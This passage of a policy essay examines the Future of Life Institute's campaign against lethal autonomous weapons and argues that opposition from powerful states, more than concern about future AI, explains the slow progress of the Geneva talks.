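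The institute followed the letter with a pledge in 2018, in which more than 160 companies and organisations and about 2,400 people promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. It has kept lobbying governments for a treaty while also campaigning for limits on frontier models. When the 2026 conference ended, the institute's founder, Max Tegmark, complained that states were content to talk for a fourteenth year "while these weapons enable atrocities".

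Donors gave the institute money because they feared extreme risks, and it spent some of that money opposing weapons that armies were starting to build. Without the future-risk framing, the campaign for a treaty would probably have had less money and fewer famous scientists. It would still have existed, because human rights groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, a year before the institute began.

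The pledge may also do little to restrain those who sign it. Hassabis signed it and later co-wrote the 2025 post announcing Google's new AI principles, which dropped its old promise on weapons. Musk signed too, and his company xAI later agreed to lift its ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon on unclassified systems. Neither step necessarily broke the pledge, which covers only lethal autonomous weapons, but both made it easier for armed forces to use the companies' models.

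Like the Geneva talks, the institute's campaign concentrates on machines that choose and attack their own targets. It overlooks software that gives an officer the name of a possible target, which would make a less frightening film. Lucy Suchman's criticism of the killer robot image applies to the campaign fairly well.

### The veto that was already there

Opposition from powerful states explains the slow progress in Geneva better than preoccupation with future AI does. The strongest evidence comes from the previous review conference, in December 2021, where a large group of countries wanted to negotiate binding rules. The United States and Russia were among those that resisted, and the conference agreed only to more discussion. This was eleven months before the release of ChatGPT, when few diplomats had heard of frontier models. The forum has reached much the same result since concern about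 future AI took hold.

Britain opposed a ban on autonomous weapons in 2015, eight years before it hosted the Bletchley summit, and it resisted binding rules on them in 2026. It did as much as any government to put extreme AI risk on the diplomatic agenda, but this leadership on frontier AI did not change its position on weapons in either direction. Its resistance in 2026 therefore does not by itself support the cover claim.

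Russia would have had no reason to go along with a summit about targeting software in 2023, and the United States was then willing to sign statements about military AI but not a treaty. Such a summit might still have achieved something, and a critic could argue that Britain and others used their influence that year on the wrong subject.

Belief in AI's future power may also have slowed the international talks, because a government that expects AI to decide the next war has a stronger reason to refuse limits now. American officials do talk about AI as decisive in future wars. But it is hard to separate this fear of losing a race from armies' ordinary reluctance to give up a weapon that works. Armies gave up blinding lasers more easily because they had little need for them.

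Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as Løvold recommends. Campaigners and smaller states did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia, the United States and China joined neither treaty, so a similar one on autonomous weapons might shame the largest producers but would not bind them.
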